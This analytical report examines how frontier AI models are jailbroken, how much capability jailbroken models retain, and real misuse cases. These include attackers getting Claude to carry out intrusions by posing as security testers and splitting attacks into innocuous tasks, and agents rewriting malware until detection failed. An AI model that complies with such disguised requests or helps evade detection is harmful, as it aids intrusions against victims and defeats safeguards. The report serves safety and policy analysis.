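This proof shows that such models exist. It doesn't establish how much effort a puzzle of this kind would take against Fable 5, or whether the model would comply after solving it, since refusal training still applies. The proof also doesn't rule out defending a served model by reviewing its traffic later. The filter has a fraction of a second to decide, but Anthropic keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, so an investigator looking into a suspicious account can use far more computing power on a saved prompt than the filter could. She can close the account if she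 finds something, although the attacker will already have the answer.

The classifier could process the full text of the "fix this code" request, which did not need a puzzle to get through, but it could not determine whether the code belonged to the person asking. More computing power would not have helped. Anthropic says in its guide to the safeguards that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk category differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation. A filter that has only the text cannot reliably determine either. Checking who the customer is can help. Blocking more code can also help, but it makes the model a worse programming tool.

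CNAS reaches a similar view of perfect security by a simpler argument. A model learns when to refuse from examples, and no set of examples covers every possible request, so some gap always remains. Defenders can still make the gaps very hard to find. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a defence for which testers found no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, although they did find narrower ones. That was an achievement, but AISI's automated method appeared the following month.

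The government could have set a demanding standard that a developer can meet, such as a limit on the severity of known jailbreaks or a deadline for blocking them. Anthropic has since promised to start work on a defence as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. A standard of no jailbreaks would have taken every leading model off the market. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale throughout the June dispute, would have failed it in April, when AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of testing.

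## How much capability a jailbroken model keeps

An attacker who gets past a model's safeguards still needs the model to give good answers. Experiments in 2024 and 2025 suggested that jailbreaks often make the answers worse, which would leave a developer some protection after its safeguards failed. Newer experiments on stronger models found that most of this protection is gone, at least for single questions.

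### Empty jailbreaks

One team reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and gave an example that appeared to contain instructions for a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. Many researchers had been counting any answer that wasn't an outright refusal as a success.

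A jailbroken model might answer poorly because it is still partly refusing or because the jailbreak has made it less capable. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues ran two experiments with 37 jailbreaks. In the first, they used Dolphin, an open-weight model whose makers had removed its safety training, so refusal could not explain poor answers. In the second, they applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to make the answers worse.

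Even then, the protection was inconsistent. A few jailbreaks, which use a second AI model to rewrite the request or argue for it, did get detailed answers. An attacker who tried every jailbreak on every request and kept the best answer would have scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on each of the three models attacked.

### The jailbreak tax

Souly and colleagues scored answers by how specific and convincing they were, but an answer can be both and still be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured correctness instead, and gave the loss a name and a formula:

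jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the fraction of a model's normal accuracy that is lost under a jailbreak. Normal accuracy is measured when the model has no reason to refuse. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right and gets 60% right through a jailbreak, the tax is (80 − 60)/80, or 25%. Nikolić and colleagues left out questions that the model still refused, so their figure measures the quality of the answers and not how often the jailbreak works.

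To measure how much capability a jailbroken model keeps, researchers needed questions with known answers, so they couldn't ask for bomb recipes. Instead, they made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, either by instruction or by extra training, and then jailbroke them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safety training and reworded maths problems to be about things like bombs and drug trafficking. In the harmless version of one problem, the model correctly worked out that one worker earned 20 kilograms more cargo than another. When the cargo was changed to contraband, the jailbroken model explained its working in detail but gave the wrong answer of 7 kilograms.

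The eight jailbreaks tested reduced accuracy by very different amounts, and a jailbreak's success rate did not predict the size of the loss. Some barely reduced accuracy at all. One of the methods that had done best in Souly and colleagues' tests reduced a model's accuracy on school maths by as much as 91%, so many of the convincing answers in those tests may have been wrong. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two jailbreaks overcame the refusals more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

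Nikolić and colleagues also compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the larger ones did not keep a larger share of their capability when jailbroken. This was the most reassuring finding for developers, since it suggested that jailbreaking would still weaken models as they improved.

### Zhu and colleagues' tests on Claude

By contrast, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that newer models stay capable when jailbroken. They work at Anthropic, which had little to gain from reporting that its models stay useful to attackers, so there is no obvious reason to suspect them of exaggerating.

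Zhu and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from people who had attacked real safeguards, including outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme and expert testers working with the British and US governments. Nineteen disguised the question in a cipher, and the rest used role play and other tricks. The researchers applied the jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice biology questions, which were harmless stand-ins for questions about weapons.

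They also tried ten ways of asking each question, such as telling the model to decode the text first or to criticise its own reasoning, and kept the best score. A determined attacker would experiment in the same way. No single way of asking was best in more than about a fifth of cases, so using only one would have made the jailbroken models look weaker than they were. They chose the baseline scores in the same way.

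The table gives scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the average tax across all five sets. The averages in the four middle rows are calculated from the scores that Zhu and colleagues published.

| Model | GPQA, normal | GPQA, jailbroken | Tax on GPQA | Average tax, five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 27% | 24.3% |
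| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% | 7.7% |

Haiku 4.5's tax on GPQA, for example, is (64.6 − 39.1)/64.6, or 39%. "Maximum thinking" means the model could reason at length before it answered.

Much of the improvement comes from decoding ciphers. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not, and a model that decoded the question was much more likely to answer it correctly. Jailbreaks that didn't use a cipher reduced Haiku's performance considerably, but most reduced the larger models' performance by less than 10%.

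The difference between ciphers and rewriting may also explain why Nikolić and colleagues saw no benefit from larger models. The jailbreaks that most damaged performance in their tests used a second AI model to rewrite the request. Rewriting can muddle a question for any model, while a cipher leaves it intact for a model that can decode it. Zhu and colleagues did not test rewriting attacks, so those may still greatly reduce Opus 4.6's performance.

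Most of Opus 4.6's average tax of 7.7% comes from CloningScenarios, a set of questions on long, multi-step procedures for copying DNA. Its score there fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, a tax of about 25%. Its average tax on the other four sets was 3.5%, and on one of them it lost nothing. The normal scores on CloningScenarios are all multiples of one thirty-third, which suggests that the set has just 33 questions. If so, each question changes the score by about three points, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

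Zhu and colleagues think jailbreaks damage reasoning more than recall. They estimated how much reasoning each question set needs by comparing scores with and without reasoning before the answer. The difference was 25 points on GPQA and 1 point on a set that mainly tests knowledge. Averaged over all models, the tax was 21.8% on GPQA and 12.0% on the knowledge questions. They call the pattern suggestive because five sets are too few to establish it.

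Opus 4.6 may have struggled with CloningScenarios partly because the disguised questions were so long, and not only because they required several steps of reasoning. The model tended to lose more accuracy when a jailbreak added more text to a question. The typical jailbreak added almost 16,000 tokens to a CloningScenarios question, compared with about 2,200 to a GPQA question.

The multiple-choice format makes the capability loss from jailbreaking look smaller than it is. GPQA offers four options, so guessing gets about 25%. Haiku scored 39.6 points above that normally and 14.1 points above it when jailbroken, so it lost about 64% of its ability beyond guessing. For Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, correcting for guessing raises the loss only from 6% to about 8%. The models also received the answer options in plain text, so a model that failed to decode the question could still have picked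 the most plausible option, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would have no list of options to give it.

Zhu and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models but expect similar results for other developers' models. AISI's experience with systems from several leading companies supports this. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI wrote that the forbidden information its universal jailbreaks drew out was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

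A jailbreak with a low tax is worth the trouble only if the jailbroken model is better than the models the attacker can already use. With maximum thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored 87.3% on GPQA, while Opus 4.5 scored 83.3% without a jailbreak. If the attacker can download an open-weight model that also scores 83.3%, the jailbreak adds four points, and a jailbreak of Opus 4.6 with a tax above about 10% would leave the attacker worse off than using the open-weight model. Jailbreaking Haiku 4.5 would not help this attacker.

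### Longer tasks

Attackers increasingly want models to carry out tasks, not just answer questions. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test with an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as web search. They used a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals and gave it 30 biology tasks under each of nine jailbreaks.

The average tax was 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions. This reduced the agent's score from 58.6% to about 35%. Losses ranged from 1.7% under one simple cipher to 75.6% under another jailbreak. The strongest attack on single questions did much worse against the agent, though Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the way they adapted it.

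An agent is harder to disguise than a question, because if the agent decodes its instructions and then works in plain English, a monitor can read everything that follows. Zhu and colleagues therefore told the agent to stay in cipher throughout, but only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns stayed disguised, depending on the cipher. The 40% figure could be wrong in either direction, since a more skilful attacker might lose less capability and an agent that always stayed in cipher might lose more.

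Small losses also compound over many steps. In a 32-step break-in, like the simulated network attack that AISI uses to test models, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish about 73% of its attempts if every step had to work. If a jailbreak lowered its per-step success rate to 97%, it would finish only 38%. A loss of about 2% per step therefore cuts the completion rate by about 48%. Real agents can notice mistakes and try again, which would reduce the effect.

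For now, jailbreaking reduces agents' capability enough to give some protection. It would be unwise to rely on this for long, because the loss on single questions was 33% for Anthropic's smallest model but under 8% for its best one.

### Why a jailbreak needs two scores

A jailbroken model that keeps its abilities is still no use to an attacker if a classifier blocks the exchange. Most of the 28 jailbreaks did not defeat Anthropic's current classifiers, but the strongest got past them on 92% to 100% of test prompts and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

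Zhu and colleagues measured this with 25 harmful biology prompts on the three models that had these classifiers. Multiplying the share of prompts that get through by the share of its accuracy the model keeps gives a rough estimate of how useful each kind of jailbreak is.

| Jailbreak | Prompts that get through | Accuracy lost | Rough usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest | 92% to 100% | Under 5% | At least 87% |
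| The runner-up, on two of the models | 84% | 10% to 14% | 72% to 76% |
| Some complex ciphers | 52% to 92% | About a third | 35% to 61% |
| Most of the others | Almost none | From almost nothing to a large share | Almost nothing |

Accuracy or evasion alone would be a misleading measure of an attack. Opus 4.6 reads a simple cipher without difficulty and stays as accurate as it does under the strongest attack, but the classifier catches the cipher. The best of the complex ciphers evades the classifier nearly as well as the strongest attack, but the model loses about a third of its accuracy.

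Multiplying the two scores gives only an approximate result, because they come from different questions. The sample is also small. Even if all 25 prompts got through, the classifier might still block around one in ten over a longer run. The test covered only the classifier, so the evasion figures don't account for Anthropic's ability to review saved traffic and close accounts.

In 135 versions of the strongest attack, Zhu and colleagues found no trade-off between evading the classifier and preserving the quality of the model's answers. They advise developers not to count on a jailbreak tax, the loss of capability caused by a jailbreak, when arguing that a model is safe to release.

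### How hard the safeguards are to pass

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. By the end of 2025 they had found one in every system they tested, but finding them was taking longer. They jailbroke one model in 10 minutes with a technique that was already public. Another model, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and required a new technique. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against most heavily.

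Other subjects had much weaker protection. Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team (the staff who pose as attackers), said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that getting past safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The latest published time is roughly six hours, which the team needed to get past GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reported this test. That is a big improvement if the earlier 10 minutes is a fair comparison, though the models and tasks differed.

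Work that takes some of the world's best testers six hours would take a beginner far longer. But a state-backed group can easily spare an expert for a day, and one expert who publishes a working jailbreak saves everyone else the effort until the provider blocks it.

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), the research group FAR.AI estimated the cost in money. The group built jailbreaks by combining simple techniques, most of them already public, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-chosen ones on four leading models. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological, explosives, and hacking.

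| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by experts | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure, from FAR.AI's summary *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, applies only to an attacker who uses the same method. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that learn from the target's replies, the most powerful kind, so the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't prove that those models are secure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

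An attacker blocked by Fable 5's safeguards can jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $58 instead, so Anthropic's stronger safeguards deny the attacker only the capabilities that Fable 5 has beyond those of a jailbroken Grok 4.5.

### Attacks that learn from refusals

In June 2026, Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence published a study that included attacks that adapt to the target model's replies. The later, expanded version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), covers 7,826 harmful requests, from insults to malware. An open-weight model that does not refuse requests wrote the jailbreaks. Five other models judged the answers, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four rated the answer harmful.

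| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search that explores many rewrites and learns from replies | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| One attempt at persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role play | 0.2% | 0.04% |

These attack success rates depend heavily on the judges. The original June version of *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used a simple majority of three judges and put the best attack's success rate on Opus 4.8 at between 11% and 12%. In the later version, the search and persuasion attacks combined have a success rate of 2.7% on Fable 5, which would fall to 0.8% if all five judges had to agree.

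Fable 5 did best on cybersecurity, the subject that worried the US government. The search attack succeeded on 0.6% of cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 (four successes), compared with 11.4% of those to Opus 4.8. This fits Anthropic's decision to make Fable 5 unusually cautious about code. Fable 5 did worst on misinformation, where the combined success rate was 21.7%. Misleading articles are easy to write without a frontier model, so those successes probably added little to what an attacker could already do.

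Fable 5 also replied to only 56% of the search and persuasion attempts, against 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the search attempts that got a reply, the two models' jailbreak rates were almost equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against this attack came largely from declining to engage.

That is still an advantage, because an attacker can't use an empty reply. Some of the empty replies may also have come from Anthropic's classifiers, which return no content when they block a request. Franco writes that the study did not model filters and monitoring, which would lower the success rates in practice. If classifiers did cause some of the empty replies, the rates already include part of that protection.

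A newer model is not always harder to jailbreak. When Franco later tested Fable 5.1, the combined success rate of the attacks was 8.2%, three times the rate for Fable 5. The main weakness was persuasion, which worked 7.6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from better attacks, because Franco had switched to a newer attacking model. But a stronger attacker alone would not explain why, under the search attack, Fable 5.1 resisted better than Fable 5 on child safety and worse on most other subjects.

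None of these percentages measures how much capability an attacker gains. The judges decided whether an answer was harmful, not whether it was correct or whether the attacker could have found it elsewhere. The attacking model did not refuse requests, so it could have tried to answer the same ones directly. To measure the gain, Franco would have had to compare the attacking model's answers with Claude's.

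### What people can do with a model's help

A correct answer helps only someone who can use it. Researchers have tested this by giving one group access to AI models and limiting another to the internet.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without it (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). Scores from experts who used only the internet were available for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three.

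The models' safeguards were on during this trial, but most participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. Much of the benefit therefore required no jailbreak, and a jailbreak could add only what the safeguards had blocked. The models also often did better alone than when novices used them. Zhu and colleagues kept the best of ten ways of asking each question, so an inexperienced attacker would probably get worse results from a jailbroken model than they did.

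AISI found a similar benefit when it asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone. The success rate rose by a smaller factor than the odds. For example, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have.

Laboratory work is harder to learn from a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial, in a real laboratory, of AI help for novices in this kind of biology. Around 6% of participants completed the whole series of tasks, and the group with AI was no more likely to do so than the group with the internet alone. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

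The two 2026 trials are compatible if novices mostly lack practical skill rather than information. But because so few people finished, the laboratory trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and later ones may give better advice. AISI reports that novices in its own studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better, though that may only be because the keenest participants asked more questions.

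None of these trials compared people using a jailbroken model with people using a model whose safeguards worked, so the results measure the effect of access to AI, not of a jailbreak. The trials also concern biology, where someone has to do the work by hand. In hacking, the model can carry out much of the attack itself, so a user's lack of skill is likely to be less of an obstacle.

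## A jailbroken Claude in a state-linked spying campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software with little supervision. The company concluded that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state were using it to break into organisations' networks and copy their data. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes this as the first documented large-scale cyberattack that an AI carried out largely by itself.

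### How the group used Claude

The group first built a program that gave Claude its tasks, connected it to hacking tools and tracked progress. An operator entered a target, and several copies of Claude mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses and reported back. Once the operator approved, Claude broke in, collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

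Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators told it they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing a client's defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The jailbreak used plain language, so it probably weakened the model's abilities only slightly, unlike many of the ciphers in laboratory tests.

Most of the figures below come from the November report. The number of human decisions comes from Anthropic's shorter post of the same title. The time to detection comes from the December 2025 congressional testimony of Logan Graham, who leads the company's research on dangerous capabilities (House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026)).

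| Measure | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|
| Targets | About 30, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies |
| Confirmed intrusions | "A handful" |
| Claude's share of the tactical work | 80% to 90% |
| Important human decisions | Perhaps 4 to 6 per hacking campaign |
| First confirmed attack to detection | Within two weeks |
| Investigation, account bans and warnings to victims | The next ten days |

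The 80% to 90% figure covers work done during the attacks and appears to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had to build the framework and that this was the hardest part, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

Once the framework existed, the operators had much less to do. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and exploiting it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude did not move from scouting to breaking in without that approval.

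Anthropic also overstated Claude's speed at first, reporting thousands of requests per second. A day later, it corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second, which is still far faster than a person can type.

### What the attackers gained

Claude mainly saved the attackers labour. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude, with one human in charge, did the work of a ten-person team. The tools were mostly open-source ones that security testers use every day, such as network scanners and password crackers, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. A state agency could have hired ten hackers to do the same things, but with Claude it could attack more targets with the staff it had.

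Claude's mistakes reduced this gain. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The few operators therefore had to check all its results, which took up some of the time it was supposed to save them.

Outside experts could not judge how much AI had helped the attackers. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were all off the shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other organisations recognise the same attacker. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that readers still didn't know which tasks AI had speeded up and which ordinary tools could have done as well.

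Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. Anthropic did not answer requests from BleepingComputer, a security news site, for technical details. The site also quoted a researcher who called the report "marketing guff".

The criticism gives little reason to doubt that the campaign happened, since a company would not gain much by inventing a case in which spies misused its product. But it does weaken the ten-person estimate, because testing that figure requires comparing the group's results with and without Claude, and Anthropic saw only the attacks that used Claude.

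Later cases make a large gain in scale more believable, especially for people who could never have hired a team. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a French-speaking activist who used Claude against 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist also built a search engine for the stolen data that let anyone look up supporters of a political movement by name. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) questions the old assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication shows how dangerous they are.

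The evidence on new techniques has also changed since 2025. The activist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude examine security products around the clock, and one of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. In May 2026 Google reported that it believed AI had helped develop an attacker's working exploit for an unknown flaw, the first such case it had seen (Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*).

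Anthropic says that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. The new flaws don't contradict this, because attackers have always looked for flaws and AI only speeds up the search. But the speed matters to victims, because if a model finds a flaw before the software's developer does, no fix exists when the attack comes.

### What Anthropic could see and do

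Because Claude ran on Anthropic's computers, the company had a record of much of the operation. Automated checks flagged the activity, and human investigators then identified the targets. According to the logs, the operators worked roughly from nine to six, took lunch breaks and weekends off, and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Anthropic used these work patterns, along with technical evidence and the choice of targets, to link the group to the Chinese state.

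The company closed the accounts, warned affected organisations where it thought that was appropriate, and passed information to the authorities and other AI developers. It also improved its classifiers for everyone.

All of this came after some of the intrusions had succeeded. Graham told Congress that the delay occurred because the group hid where its traffic came from, divided the work among many accounts, and disguised it as legitimate testing. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, suggested that any request to find weaknesses should set off an immediate alarm. That would have caught this group sooner, but it would also have flagged every security team that uses Claude to check its own systems.

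Faster detection could still have prevented much of the damage. Suppose the group had attacked 30 targets at an even pace over two weeks and broken into five. If Anthropic had stopped it after one day, the group would have attacked about two targets and had roughly a 30% chance of getting into at least one. The real benefit would probably have been smaller, because the group attacked several targets at once.

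Detection within a day would be too slow to stop some of the criminals described in the September 2026 report. One of them went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. To protect the first victim, a provider has to block the attack while it is under way, which means relying on automated classifiers.

Closing the accounts also did not remove the attackers from networks they had already entered. Claude had created hidden accounts on some victims' systems, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams. Those teams could continue without Claude, so Anthropic's warning was more useful to the affected organisations than its bans.

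Stolen API keys make the logs less useful. The French-speaking activist ran the whole month-long campaign on other people's keys and switched between them, so that the requests blended in with the owners' own.

### If the group had run its own model

An open-weight model on the group's own computers would have left fewer traces.

| Evidence or remedy | With Claude | With a privately run open-weight model |
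|---|---|---|
| The operators' instructions | Anthropic could read them | Only the group could read them |
| Scans, logins and data leaving a victim's network | The victim could see them | The victim could see them |
| Links between the victims | Anthropic could find many in one set of logs | Victims or investigators would have to compare records |
| Ways to stop the attack | Close accounts, add classifiers, repair victims' systems | Repair victims' systems or find the attackers' computers |

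An attacker who runs a model locally is hidden from any provider, but defenders may still detect the attack. The attacker has to connect to the victim's network, and Beaumont argued that existing security products can recognise these techniques. An expert quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) therefore went too far in warning that such an attacker can operate with "zero visibility to any provider or defender". The victims would still lose Anthropic's warning, which matters most to those who have not noticed the break-in themselves.

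Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group had used Claude when it could have built something private. She suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers wanted Washington to notice them, but people who want attention don't usually route their traffic through a private network to hide where it comes from. Graham's simpler explanation was that the group probably chose Claude because it was good at programming and at working alone. A private model would have been harder to detect, but it would probably have made more mistakes, because open-weight models were months behind at hacking in 2025.

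That trade-off has since shifted in favour of models that attackers run themselves. In July 2026 Lawfare discussed a hacker who had met very little resistance when using Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It argued that he could now automate the work just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model he could run himself. If so, jailbreaking the two served models would no longer give him an advantage in routine hacking, and using them would still expose his activity to their providers.

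### A hacker who tried both kinds of model

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented a case from 2026 in which an attacker had set up both kinds of model. He was a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai who called himself KnYuan. He used DeepSeek, an open-weight model, to choose targets and attack them. He reached it through DeepSeek's own API instead of running it himself, so the company could in principle have monitored him and closed his account. Unit 42 does not report that it did either.

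OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests that broke its rules, and after further attempts the company disabled an account that it believed belonged to the campaign. It did this before Unit 42 shared its findings. KnYuan had also installed Claude Code, but the surviving history shows only connection tests and one request to install software. Unit 42 infers that the American companies' safeguards probably pushed him towards DeepSeek. The evidence for this is good for OpenAI's models but weak for Claude, because he may never have asked Claude to attack anything.

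UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* goes further and says KnYuan used neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, for attacks. Unit 42 is more cautious about Codex. It found signs that he had used Codex in the folders where he developed exploits, but he had set the tool not to save its responses, so no conversations survived.

DeepSeek worked quickly but did not break into any systems on its own. On May 7, 2026, it tried one kind of software, abandoned the targets as not worth the effort, and looked for a more promising flaw. It found 25,209 possible targets in China, sampled about 100 and identified three with vulnerable versions. The attack needed a form that anyone could use without logging in, and DeepSeek found none. Unit 42 calls this a narrow failure, which seems generous, since requiring a login is a very common defence. KnYuan, working by hand,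 took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

Investigators learned all this because the AI agent made a mistake. When KnYuan told it to start a file server, it exposed his entire home folder to the internet, including his passwords for AI services, his target lists and the attack logs. Without that mistake, Unit 42 might have seen the attacks on victims but would have been much less likely to learn which model was used.

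### Russian spies who used Claude

Another espionage group used Claude despite the risk of discovery. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian operation that it links to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known hacking group. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

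The group gave Claude a job that normally takes skilled programmers a long time. AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware. If a product did, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until it went undetected. The gain was again in speed, but this time it weakened a standard defence. Attackers usually have to start over each time defenders learn to recognise a tool, and the agents let the group do that quickly.

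Anthropic says it disrupted the operation but gives no date for the first attack, so outsiders can't tell whether it caught this group faster than it caught the Chinese one. It found no attacks that used Fable or Mythos models in the period the report covers, December 2025 to August 2026. This is encouraging but weak evidence that those models' safeguards work, because the public had access to Fable 5 for only about two months of that time.

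TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since adopting AI, according to OODA Loop. The increase may have other causes as well. CybersecAsia reports that these hackers still want Western models but find the safeguards time-consuming to bypass, and prefer DeepSeek because it is cheap.

TeamT5 could not always identify the model behind an attack. When Anthropic catches someone misusing Claude, it already knows which model they used, but an attacker with a private model usually has to make a mistake like KnYuan's before anyone else learns of it. Published cases therefore probably overstate the share of attackers who use served models.
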